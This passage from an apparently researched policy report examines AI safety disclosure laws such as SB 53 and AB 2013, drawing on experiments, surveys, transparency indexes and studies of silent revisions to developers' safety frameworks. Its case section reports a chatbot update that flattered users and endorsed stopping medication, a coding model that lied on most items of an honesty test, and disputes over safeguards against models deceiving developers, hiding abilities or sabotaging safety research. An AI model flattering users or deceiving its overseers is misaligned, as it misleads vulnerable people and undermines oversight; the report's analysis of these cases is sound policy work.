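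Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Buyers repeatedly see a model's ordinary errors but don't learn whether it would have helped a terrorist, so they are likely to stay too trusting about the risks SB 53 covers.

### When the adviser has something to gain

A developer that writes a system card is assessing a product it wants to sell. Accountants, doctors and stock analysts have conflicts of interest too. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosing them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire.

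Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins. Students acting as advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for another student, the estimator. The estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read the suggestion, and earned more for a more accurate estimate.

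Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimate was high, which gave them a reason to mislead. For some of those advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. All advisers separately recorded their own best estimate, with a reward for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how far each one had inflated the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

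| What the adviser earned more for | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the advisers' exaggeration. An estimator would have had to subtract an extra $4 from the suggestion to reach the same estimate as without disclosure. Cain and colleagues concluded that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict of interest.

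Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more. They may expect the warning to make readers discount their advice, and raise the number to compensate. They may also feel less guilty because the reader has been warned. A developer that has published a list of its model's faults might similarly feel that customers who go ahead have only themselves to blame. The comparison is limited because the advisers could write any number without penalty, while SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can still be optimistic when it chooses tests and interprets the results.

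Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, may help explain why readers don't discount enough. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that it came from a person trying to push their answer up, some that it came from a person trying to push it down, and others that it was random or that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. None of these warnings had a significant effect. The students' answers followed the suggested number, even though accuracy improved their chance of a $100 prize. If readers of system cards behave the same way, a developer's headline score will affect their judgment even after they have read that the developer designed the test.

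### How well the result has held up

Cain and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with house prices. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, from 2019, as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. But the replication, like the original, found little or no evidence that the people they advised gave higher or less accurate estimates, or discounted the advice more. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to the people they advise.

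Even the effect on advisers does not always appear. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* measured advisers' expectations in an experiment and found that they did not expect people to react drastically to disclosure, nor did they consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. This is evidence against both of Cain's explanations, at least in that setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, offers a way to reconcile the findings, which is that disclosure reminds advisers of whichever norm they believe applies. Across a series of studies, disclosure made advice less biased where people thought the norm was to put clients first, and more biased where they thought it was to look after oneself. On this account, the same transparency law could make one AI company more careful and another more self-serving, depending on what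 its staff think the industry expects of them.

Markets may also discipline advisers in ways that a one-off encounter between strangers cannot. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers with reputations at stake give clients information about coin jars. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. AI developers also compete and have reputations, but a reputation for honest advice depends on clients eventually finding out the truth, which may never happen with a model's most dangerous capabilities.

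Experiments can also make disclosure look more effective than it is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments in which disclosure works often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point applies well to AI. A safety team may sincerely believe that its model is harmless because everyone on the team has spent a year trying to make it so. A reader looking for lies would find none and might take the team's conclusion at face value.

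### Warnings taken as a sign of honesty

People sometimes trust an adviser more for having admitted a conflict of interest. In *Disclosures About Disclosures*, Taha and Petrocelli (2015) suggest that this is partly why people discount such an adviser's advice too little. In their experiment, people discounted the advice more when the adviser also had to say that the law required the disclosure. Readers of a transparency report could likewise credit a developer with candor for disclosures that California law requires. Developers could easily add a sentence at the top explaining that state law requires the risk summary, although nobody has tested this on AI documents.

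Experts may need such help too, and the case for detailed disclosure relies heavily on them. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial at a medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts over more than three years. Only some reviewers received the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. The declarations did not affect reviewers' recommendations, even when authors had reported conflicts, according to *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon news release (Maderer, 2019). They also did not change reviewers' ratings of the methods, the conclusions or the paper's objectivity.

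The reviewers may have had a good reason for this. They had the whole manuscript, so they could judge the methods themselves and may have felt that knowing about the authors' finances added little. An expert who reads only a summary of an unpublished test can't judge its methods that way and should care more about who ran it. The trial is still a reason not to assume that experts will adjust for a developer's interests just because they know about them.

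### The missing experiment on AI safety disclosures

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly given people different safety information about an AI model or its developer, such as a system-card summary or a safety rating, and measured the effect on their trust, use or willingness to pay. The experiments described so far all test other things, so the claim that AI safety disclosure improves people's choices has no direct experimental support.

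Studies of labels that identify text or images as machine-generated do not fill this gap. Such labels show where the content came from, but readers cannot learn from them whether the model behind it deceives its users or whether one developer tests more carefully than another.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by asking people who buy software for hospitals to choose between two models at different prices, and showing some of them a summary of each developer's safety tests. Varying the format would show whether a grade works better than a paragraph. Leaving a bad result out of some summaries would show whether professional buyers are any more suspicious of omissions than the receivers in Jin and colleagues' game.

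### What users, policymakers and builders say they want

Surveys provide more direct evidence about AI, although they record what people say rather than do. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people in 27 countries between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders who develop AI or integrate it into products, and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy. They rated the importance of 13 kinds of transparency, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used provided each one.

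| | End-users | Policymakers | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the 13 features (0–100) | 82 | 83 | 84 |
| Average share who said a feature was available | 47% | 60% | 65% |
| Say current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 49% | 53% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 68% | 73% |

All three groups wanted AI tools to be accurate and to protect their privacy. They differed much more in what they thought they were getting. Smith and colleagues report that importance exceeded perceived availability by an average of 35 points for end-users and 22 for policymakers. For builders, they give 17 points in one place and 19.4 in another.

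Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of power, since builders have the most influence over which kinds of transparency exist. But the survey measured perceived availability, and a published system card is available to everyone, so some of the gap must come from builders knowing where to look, as Smith and colleagues also acknowledge. The figures leave out people who answered "I don't know", and 121 of the 400 could not say whether independent audits were available. A law that requires more system cards has no direct effect on an end-user who has never heard of them. End-users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 for builders.

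The importance ratings are also too high across the board to guide a legislature. Every feature scored at least 3.97 out of 5 in every group, and respondents could rate everything as important without choosing between features. When they had to pick the three most useful features for a chatbot's answer about the Magnetic North Pole, 74% chose a plain explanation of the answer and 64% chose sources. Only 6% chose public documentation of how the system was built and its known risks, and 6% chose independent audits.

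People's priorities changed with the task. In a scenario about a long-lasting headache, 44% of end-users picked a statement of what the system should not be used for, up from 12% for the question about the North Pole. Builders imagined choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot, the closest the survey came to a purchase. The share who picked at least one governance feature, such as audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77%. But only 19% picked reports comparing the model's accuracy, fairness and safety with those of other models, and 13% picked audits. Features they could pass on to their own customers, such as explanations and confidence levels, remained more popular.

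Smith and colleagues also held a focus group with 20 end-users. Like the survey respondents, the participants mostly wanted to know whether an answer was right and what happened to their data. But some thought current rules were too weak to hold AI companies accountable, and one asked, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" People can want companies to be held accountable without wanting to read an audit report before they ask an AI a question.

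The sample is not representative of the public. Researchers recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, an online panel, and most of the others through their own professional networks. About two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa. End-users had to use generative AI in their main role to take part, so public awareness of system cards is probably below 29%.

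Interviews can reveal needs that a fixed list of 13 features would miss. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide a task and pass work to one another. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer. The researchers recorded nine hours of interviews and sorted what people said into themes.

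The builders did not agree on what transparency meant. One wanted users to know the limits of a tool, and another remarked that companies list what a product can do but rarely what it can't. A third thought it was too early to design transparency for users, because developers first needed to see the inner workings to find bugs. Another proposed logs that would let developers and users follow the agents' communication step by step. These were thirteen people at one company, so we can't tell how common each view is. But their requests point to a limit of SB 53's model-by-model reports. Developers publish these reports when they release a model, so a builder can't use them to find which of several agents introduced a particular error later.

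### Buyers who negotiate and developers who anticipate

How an individual responds to a coin jar or a questionnaire is a poor guide to how a hospital would use a disclosure. A hospital's purchasing committee can question the developer, bring in an outside expert, write conditions into the contract, or refuse to decide until it gets better evidence. It can also do worse than an individual, for instance if each member assumes that somebody else has read the safety section. Neither the laboratory studies nor the surveys observed such a committee.

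These studies also provide little evidence about how people learn over the years. The coin-jar experiment had six rounds, with feedback only in the last three. Smith and colleagues were still collecting responses when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but they treat their data as coming from a single point in time. Awareness of system cards might rise as journalists cite them, or readers might stop paying attention after repeated alarming results that lead to nothing.

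The largest gap concerns developers. An adviser in the coin-jar experiment could change only the number on a slip of paper, whereas a developer can repair the model. It may do so before customers react, as some companies in the field studies seem to have done, but that depends on how it expects readers to respond. The senders in Jin and colleagues' game predicted their readers' responses well and used those predictions to decide what to leave out.

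## Measurements of what AI developers publish

Unlike Jin and colleagues, who knew exactly what each sender in their game was hiding, researchers outside AI companies have to work from published documents. They have compared these documents with a checklist, the companies' own promises, earlier versions of the same text, and the aims of a disclosure law.

### A checklist of 100 questions

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many products. The researchers ask 100 questions about what each company discloses, mostly for its flagship model, and award a point for each satisfactory answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and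 its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company deals with problems.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose sharply in 2024 and then fell almost to its starting level.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public documents |
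| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, which could include new information |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched for information on the other six |

Scores rose in 2024 largely because the researchers asked companies for information. They kept the same 100 questions but invited companies to submit reports, then discussed the answers with many of them over several months. On average, companies made new information public on 16.6 questions. If every new disclosure earned a point, these disclosures would account for about four-fifths of the 21-point rise, although the group of companies had also changed. Some of the new information was easy to provide. For example, several companies clarified that they used no human labor to create training data.

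The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 in 2025 doesn't mean that the average company had withdrawn 18 disclosures, because the researchers had rewritten the questions. All seven questions about monitoring a model after release were new, as were four of the five about usage data. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got only 14 points.

Comparing only the companies that appeared in both editions is somewhat more informative. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. They all faced the same new questions, so harder questions alone are unlikely to explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because it did not submit a report in 2025, though Anthropic did not submit one either. Some companies clearly did disclose less than before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the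 computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of them in 2025.

IBM scored 95 points in 2025, the highest score in any edition. IBM and two smaller companies that also sell mainly to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. We would expect this pattern if business customers demand more information than private individuals do. But the sample is small, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure how much work a company put into answering. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

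Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. They disclosed more about safety tests, and most published some results, but they often said too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests of the model's abilities. A model that has already seen the answers can score well without having the skill being tested, so a customer who compares two models' published scores may be comparing how much each model memorized.

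Each question also counts equally. A company earns one point for publishing the level of risk at which it would act and one for publishing how much water it used in training. It earns the same point whether the test result it publishes is frightening or reassuring. A customer therefore cannot find the safest model by choosing the company with the highest score.

The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, so the results describe the industry before SB 53 took effect. They provide a baseline for later editions if the questions stay the same.

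### Promises to the White House

Google's promise to publish reports on its major new models, which it arguably broke with Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all eight for the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. The two agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

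OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 54% in the abstract of the published version and 53.3% in its results section. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. Only the lower figure fits the rest of the paper. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and the other five each met at most two of its three items, so the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

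A zero means only that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so the 17% does not show that most companies had left their weights unprotected. For seven of the eight commitments, the companies had never promised to publish any evidence. Only Anthropic documented an insider-threat program, so 1 company in 16, or 6%, got that point. The figure would be the same whether the other fifteen had no such program or had excellent ones they kept quiet about to avoid helping anyone trying to steal the weights. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the commitment may hardly apply in some cases, because several signatories mostly do not develop models.

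When a company publishes nothing about a commitment, we can sometimes tell whether it broke the commitment by asking why it would keep quiet. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. A company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them, so silence is fairly good evidence that it offers none. If the commitment is to publish reports on new models, silence is itself a breach. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but even OpenAI did not get the point for reporting its model's limitations. This roughly fits the theory of unraveling, since customers reward good news about performance.

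The points companies received can also mislead. The commitment to watermarking, which helps people recognize AI-generated images and sound, had the highest average score, at 92%, but companies that make no such content passed automatically. The average among the eight that do make it was 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test. For example, it is hard to say what would break a promise to "advance privacy".

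The choice of questions can greatly change how companies rank. IBM met only 53% of the items in this study, well behind OpenAI, but it came first in the 2025 index, where OpenAI was in the middle group. The study covered eight particular promises, while the index covered a wide range of topics, including data suppliers and water use.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments publish a report six months later on what they have done about each. Any commitment missing from the report would count against the company, whatever the reason for the omission. SB 53 partly meets this recommendation by requiring large developers' transparency reports to cover how they followed their frameworks.

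### Changes that developers do not announce

A developer can also rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but not to list what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader could learn about such changes from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or announcement.

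Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Seven of them had issued more than one version. Zhu traced twelve revisions in full, taking each commitment in the old text and looking for its counterpart in the new one, then checking the new text for additions. A change counted as material if it altered any of the following:

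- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how firmly the company binds itself
- what it will disclose
- what follows from a test result

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Three examples show the possible answers.

| Revision | Change | Developer's account | Classification |
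|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model became "Deploy with mitigations" | The changelog states the change | Announced |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Discussions about improving the framework went from every six months to every twelve | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not in which direction | Partially announced |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A commitment to pause or delay when safety procedures fall behind became one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" | No mention | Silent |

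Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. In the next table, the third column combines partially announced and silent changes, and the last column shows only the silent ones.

| New version | Material changes | Not clearly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% |
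| Microsoft (February 2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The totals exclude xAI because Zhu found no account of any of its four revisions to compare with the text. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. Counting them all as silent raises the share of changes that developers did not clearly announce from 64% to 71%. Half of the 88 came in June 2026, when SB 53 already required a justification for material modifications. This does not prove a violation, because the statute does not define that term and Zhu was not assessing legal compliance.

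Unclear announcements also make it easier for a developer to rewrite a promise that is expensive to keep. If customers do not notice that a safeguard has become weaker, the developer loses almost no business.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to just under half. Commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another also count as weakened. The evidence supports the claim that existing commitments tend to loosen, but it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

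Developers did not clearly announce 70% of the commitments they weakened and 52% of those they strengthened. They left 33% of the weakened commitments and 30% of the strengthened ones out of their announcements entirely, so the difference comes mostly from changes they mentioned without saying that a commitment had been weakened. For instance, one of Google DeepMind's risk thresholds had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The 2025 version compared progress only with "historical rates", which removed the number that outsiders could check, but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

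Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the first round of coding and for every reliability check, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. No second person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced a change fully, partially or not at all. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

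Most of the disagreement was about what counts as partially announced. Before re-examining the disputed cases, Zhu classed 67% of changes as not clearly announced and 53% as silent. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 30%. The first figure hardly changed, so it is safer to cite. The results also depend on the unit of counting, because a changelog that describes changes by topic will miss many individual commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead, the figures fell to 49% and 20%. No comparable study of other industries exists, so we can't say whether AI developers are unusually bad at describing their revisions.

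SB 53 has not visibly improved how clearly developers announce changes to their frameworks. They failed to clearly announce 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but Zhu gives a plausible reason to expect little from it: the justification it requires explains why a framework changed without identifying what changed. Zhu proposes that developers also list every material change and its direction.

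A marked-up copy showing all deletions and insertions would do most of this with little effort. Anthropic published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for its largest, the 2026 rewrite. Zhu traced one of those five revisions in full and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, two of which would have been unclear from the changelog and version history. Readers would still have to work out which edits mattered and in which direction they went.

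A list of changes also helps only if the developer issues a new version. In March 2025, Meta changed the text of its framework but kept the same version number. It deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered, so a model that only matched the most capable ones was no longer included.

### Training data and three gaps

One legislative committee supported AB 2013, California's law on training data, arguing that Californians cannot make informed purchases without knowing what data went into an AI product. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether laws of this kind can achieve such aims. They worked out the minimum information needed for each aim and compared it with what the law requires, rather than scoring companies. Their conclusions therefore depend on their judgment of what each aim requires.

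They describe three gaps. A law may require the wrong information for its purpose (the specification gap), there may be no one checking that companies comply and tell the truth (the enforcement gap), or accurate information may change nothing (the impact gap).

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its datasets include anything protected by copyright. An author has copyright from the moment she writes something, so almost any large collection of books and web pages will contain protected work. The developer can therefore truthfully answer yes without revealing whether it used her book.

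Shen and colleagues conclude that a writer who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book would need "membership access", a service that tells her whether the training data contains a text she submits. No current policy requires such a service, and building a good one would be difficult. A search for her exact words would miss a translation or a paraphrase. Someone with access to the data would also have to check that the service's answers were correct. She could not check them by questioning the model, because a model may have learned from her book without ever reproducing it, and researchers have shown that a model can produce a passage word for word that was not in its training data. Even a reliable answer that her book was used might not help her, since it is still unsettled whether training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful.

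Other aims need different information, as Shen and colleagues' analysis shows.

| What someone wants to know | Least information needed | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data includes any personal information | A general statement about the dataset | Yes |
| Whether the data includes one person's details | An answer to a query about that person | No |
| How well the data represents a population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
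| Whether the people who labeled the data received fair pay | Details of who did the work and what they earned | No |

The legislature had widened the specification gap while negotiating the bill. After objections about trade secrets and vague definitions, it required a "high-level summary" of the data instead of a "description" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

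Supporters of AI disclosure often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues show that American regulators rarely check those labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a false label. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink, for example, but such cases are expensive. Some AI disclosures would be harder to check than nutrition labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in juice, but nobody can examine a finished AI model and reliably work out what share of its training data was under copyright.

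AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. The Attorney General could probably sue under California's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they could not collect those penalties. Breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue.

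Being specific may also cost a developer far more than a $2,500 penalty for vagueness. A developer that names the books it used could be giving their authors evidence for a copyright claim, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

The first documents that companies posted under AB 2013 were vague to varying degrees. OpenAI published a short text saying that it used publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which AI models generate. Google published a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright, trademark, or patent protection". Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the statute. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three documents was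 specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. xAI instead sued to block the law.

Google's wording shows how a company can comply without telling readers much. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with food allergens. After the United States began requiring companies to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. A developer can likewise say that its data may contain every kind of sensitive material, which is true and legally cautious but gives readers no way to tell one dataset from another.

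More detailed disclosures would not necessarily change how developers behave. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects may have no alternative. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing disclosures in a standard format on a single website, written for journalists, academics and nonprofits that can interpret them.

### Documents and the people who use them

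None of these researchers observed customers reading the documents, so they did not measure whether disclosure led anyone to choose a safer model. At most, their results show whether customers could have used the documents to compare models. For example, a publisher that wanted to buy a model trained only on licensed text could not use the AB 2013 statements to rank Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

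Counting changes in documents does not show whether developers keep their commitments. A developer that left a strong promise in its framework but secretly ignored it would do perfectly on Zhu's measure, while one that openly replaced the promise with a weaker one and then kept it would add to the number of weakened commitments. Researchers would need evidence of conduct to learn which developer is more reliable. They could start by counting how many of a framework's promises an outsider could catch the company breaking. Microsoft's promise to discuss improvements every twelve months would probably not count, since no outsider would notice a missed meeting.

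The measurements are better evidence that disclosure enables criticism, because they are themselves criticism that published documents made possible. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani both helped write the index, the White House study and the paper on AB 2013, so the agreement among those three is weaker evidence than it looks. But Zhu worked separately, and anyone can check the results against the published frameworks. The 2024 index also shows that companies sometimes disclose more in response to outside researchers, but not that they made their models safer.

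This kind of criticism depends on old documents remaining available. Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, and could find no copies of three earlier versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main safety framework. Anthropic still publishes a list of what it changed in each version, but it has withdrawn the old versions, so readers cannot check whether the list is complete.

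## Cases: how outsiders have used AI disclosures, 2025 to 2026

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what happens after somebody points out a gap between a developer's promises and its documents. They are a poor guide to how often developers break their word, because they became known through controversy, and journalists have nothing to report when a developer runs every test it promised. Four of the five involve OpenAI, which may be more careless than its competitors or may only attract more attention. Several also depend on one nonprofit, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies and compared one document with another.

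### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published a short explanation the next day. It published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

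OpenAI wrote that it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its usual tests showed no problem, and people who tried the new version before the full release seemed to like it. Transformer had suggested that outside experts might have caught the fault. According to OpenAI, some of its own expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add such tests, to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release, and to announce even small updates.

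People could notice this fault without a system card, but the model spec still helped critics. It already required OpenAI's models not to be sycophantic, so critics could call the flattery a failure by the company's own standard, and OpenAI could hardly defend it as a matter of taste. OpenAI later disclosed in its published explanation that it had overruled its testers' doubts, which outsiders could not have learned from chatting with the model. No law required that explanation, and SB 53 would not require it today, because flattery is not a catastrophic risk.

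Critics rarely have such favorable conditions. Anyone with an account could see the problem, and OpenAI could fix it by restoring the previous version. It still took complaints to correct the problem. Customers' choices alone might have pushed the company the other way, because people in the trial had preferred the flattering model.

By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states contend that the chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, a claim that goes far beyond one update. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

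### The words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But it could not rule this out, because the model was the first to pass its thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, so it applied the "High" designation as a precaution. In the card's introduction, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

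The Midas Project compared the card with the framework and alleged that one group of safeguards was missing, those meant to stop the model from deceiving its developer, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the company's reply. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed. The company said it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

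Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and found no ambiguity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher reports that two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. She adds that OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

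Even if OpenAI had always intended this reading of its framework, it published the reading with the model instead of first amending the framework, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little beyond following a plan the company chose itself.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about two capabilities in opposite ways. It could not prove that the model had dangerous cyber capabilities, so it assumed that the model might have them. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's indirect tests may have been sound, but outsiders cannot check a judgment that the company's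 experts made in private, and this one spared the company extra work.

A numerical promise would have left less to argue about, but xAI's experience suggests it would not have settled the dispute. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a programming model that scored 71.9%, above the limit. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

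OpenAI did not concede the point about GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court or regulator has publicly settled it.

### Risk tiers missing from the system cards

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the policy that SB 53 requires. In the framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own mitigations.

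The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and found none. In September it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and that the newer document describes how its practices line up with particular regulations. The system cards report results under the Preparedness Framework, including a rating of "Critical", the highest level, for Astra's cyber capabilities. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If that is right, the cards give readers no substitute for the missing tier on loss of control, a risk OpenAI had recently been warning about.

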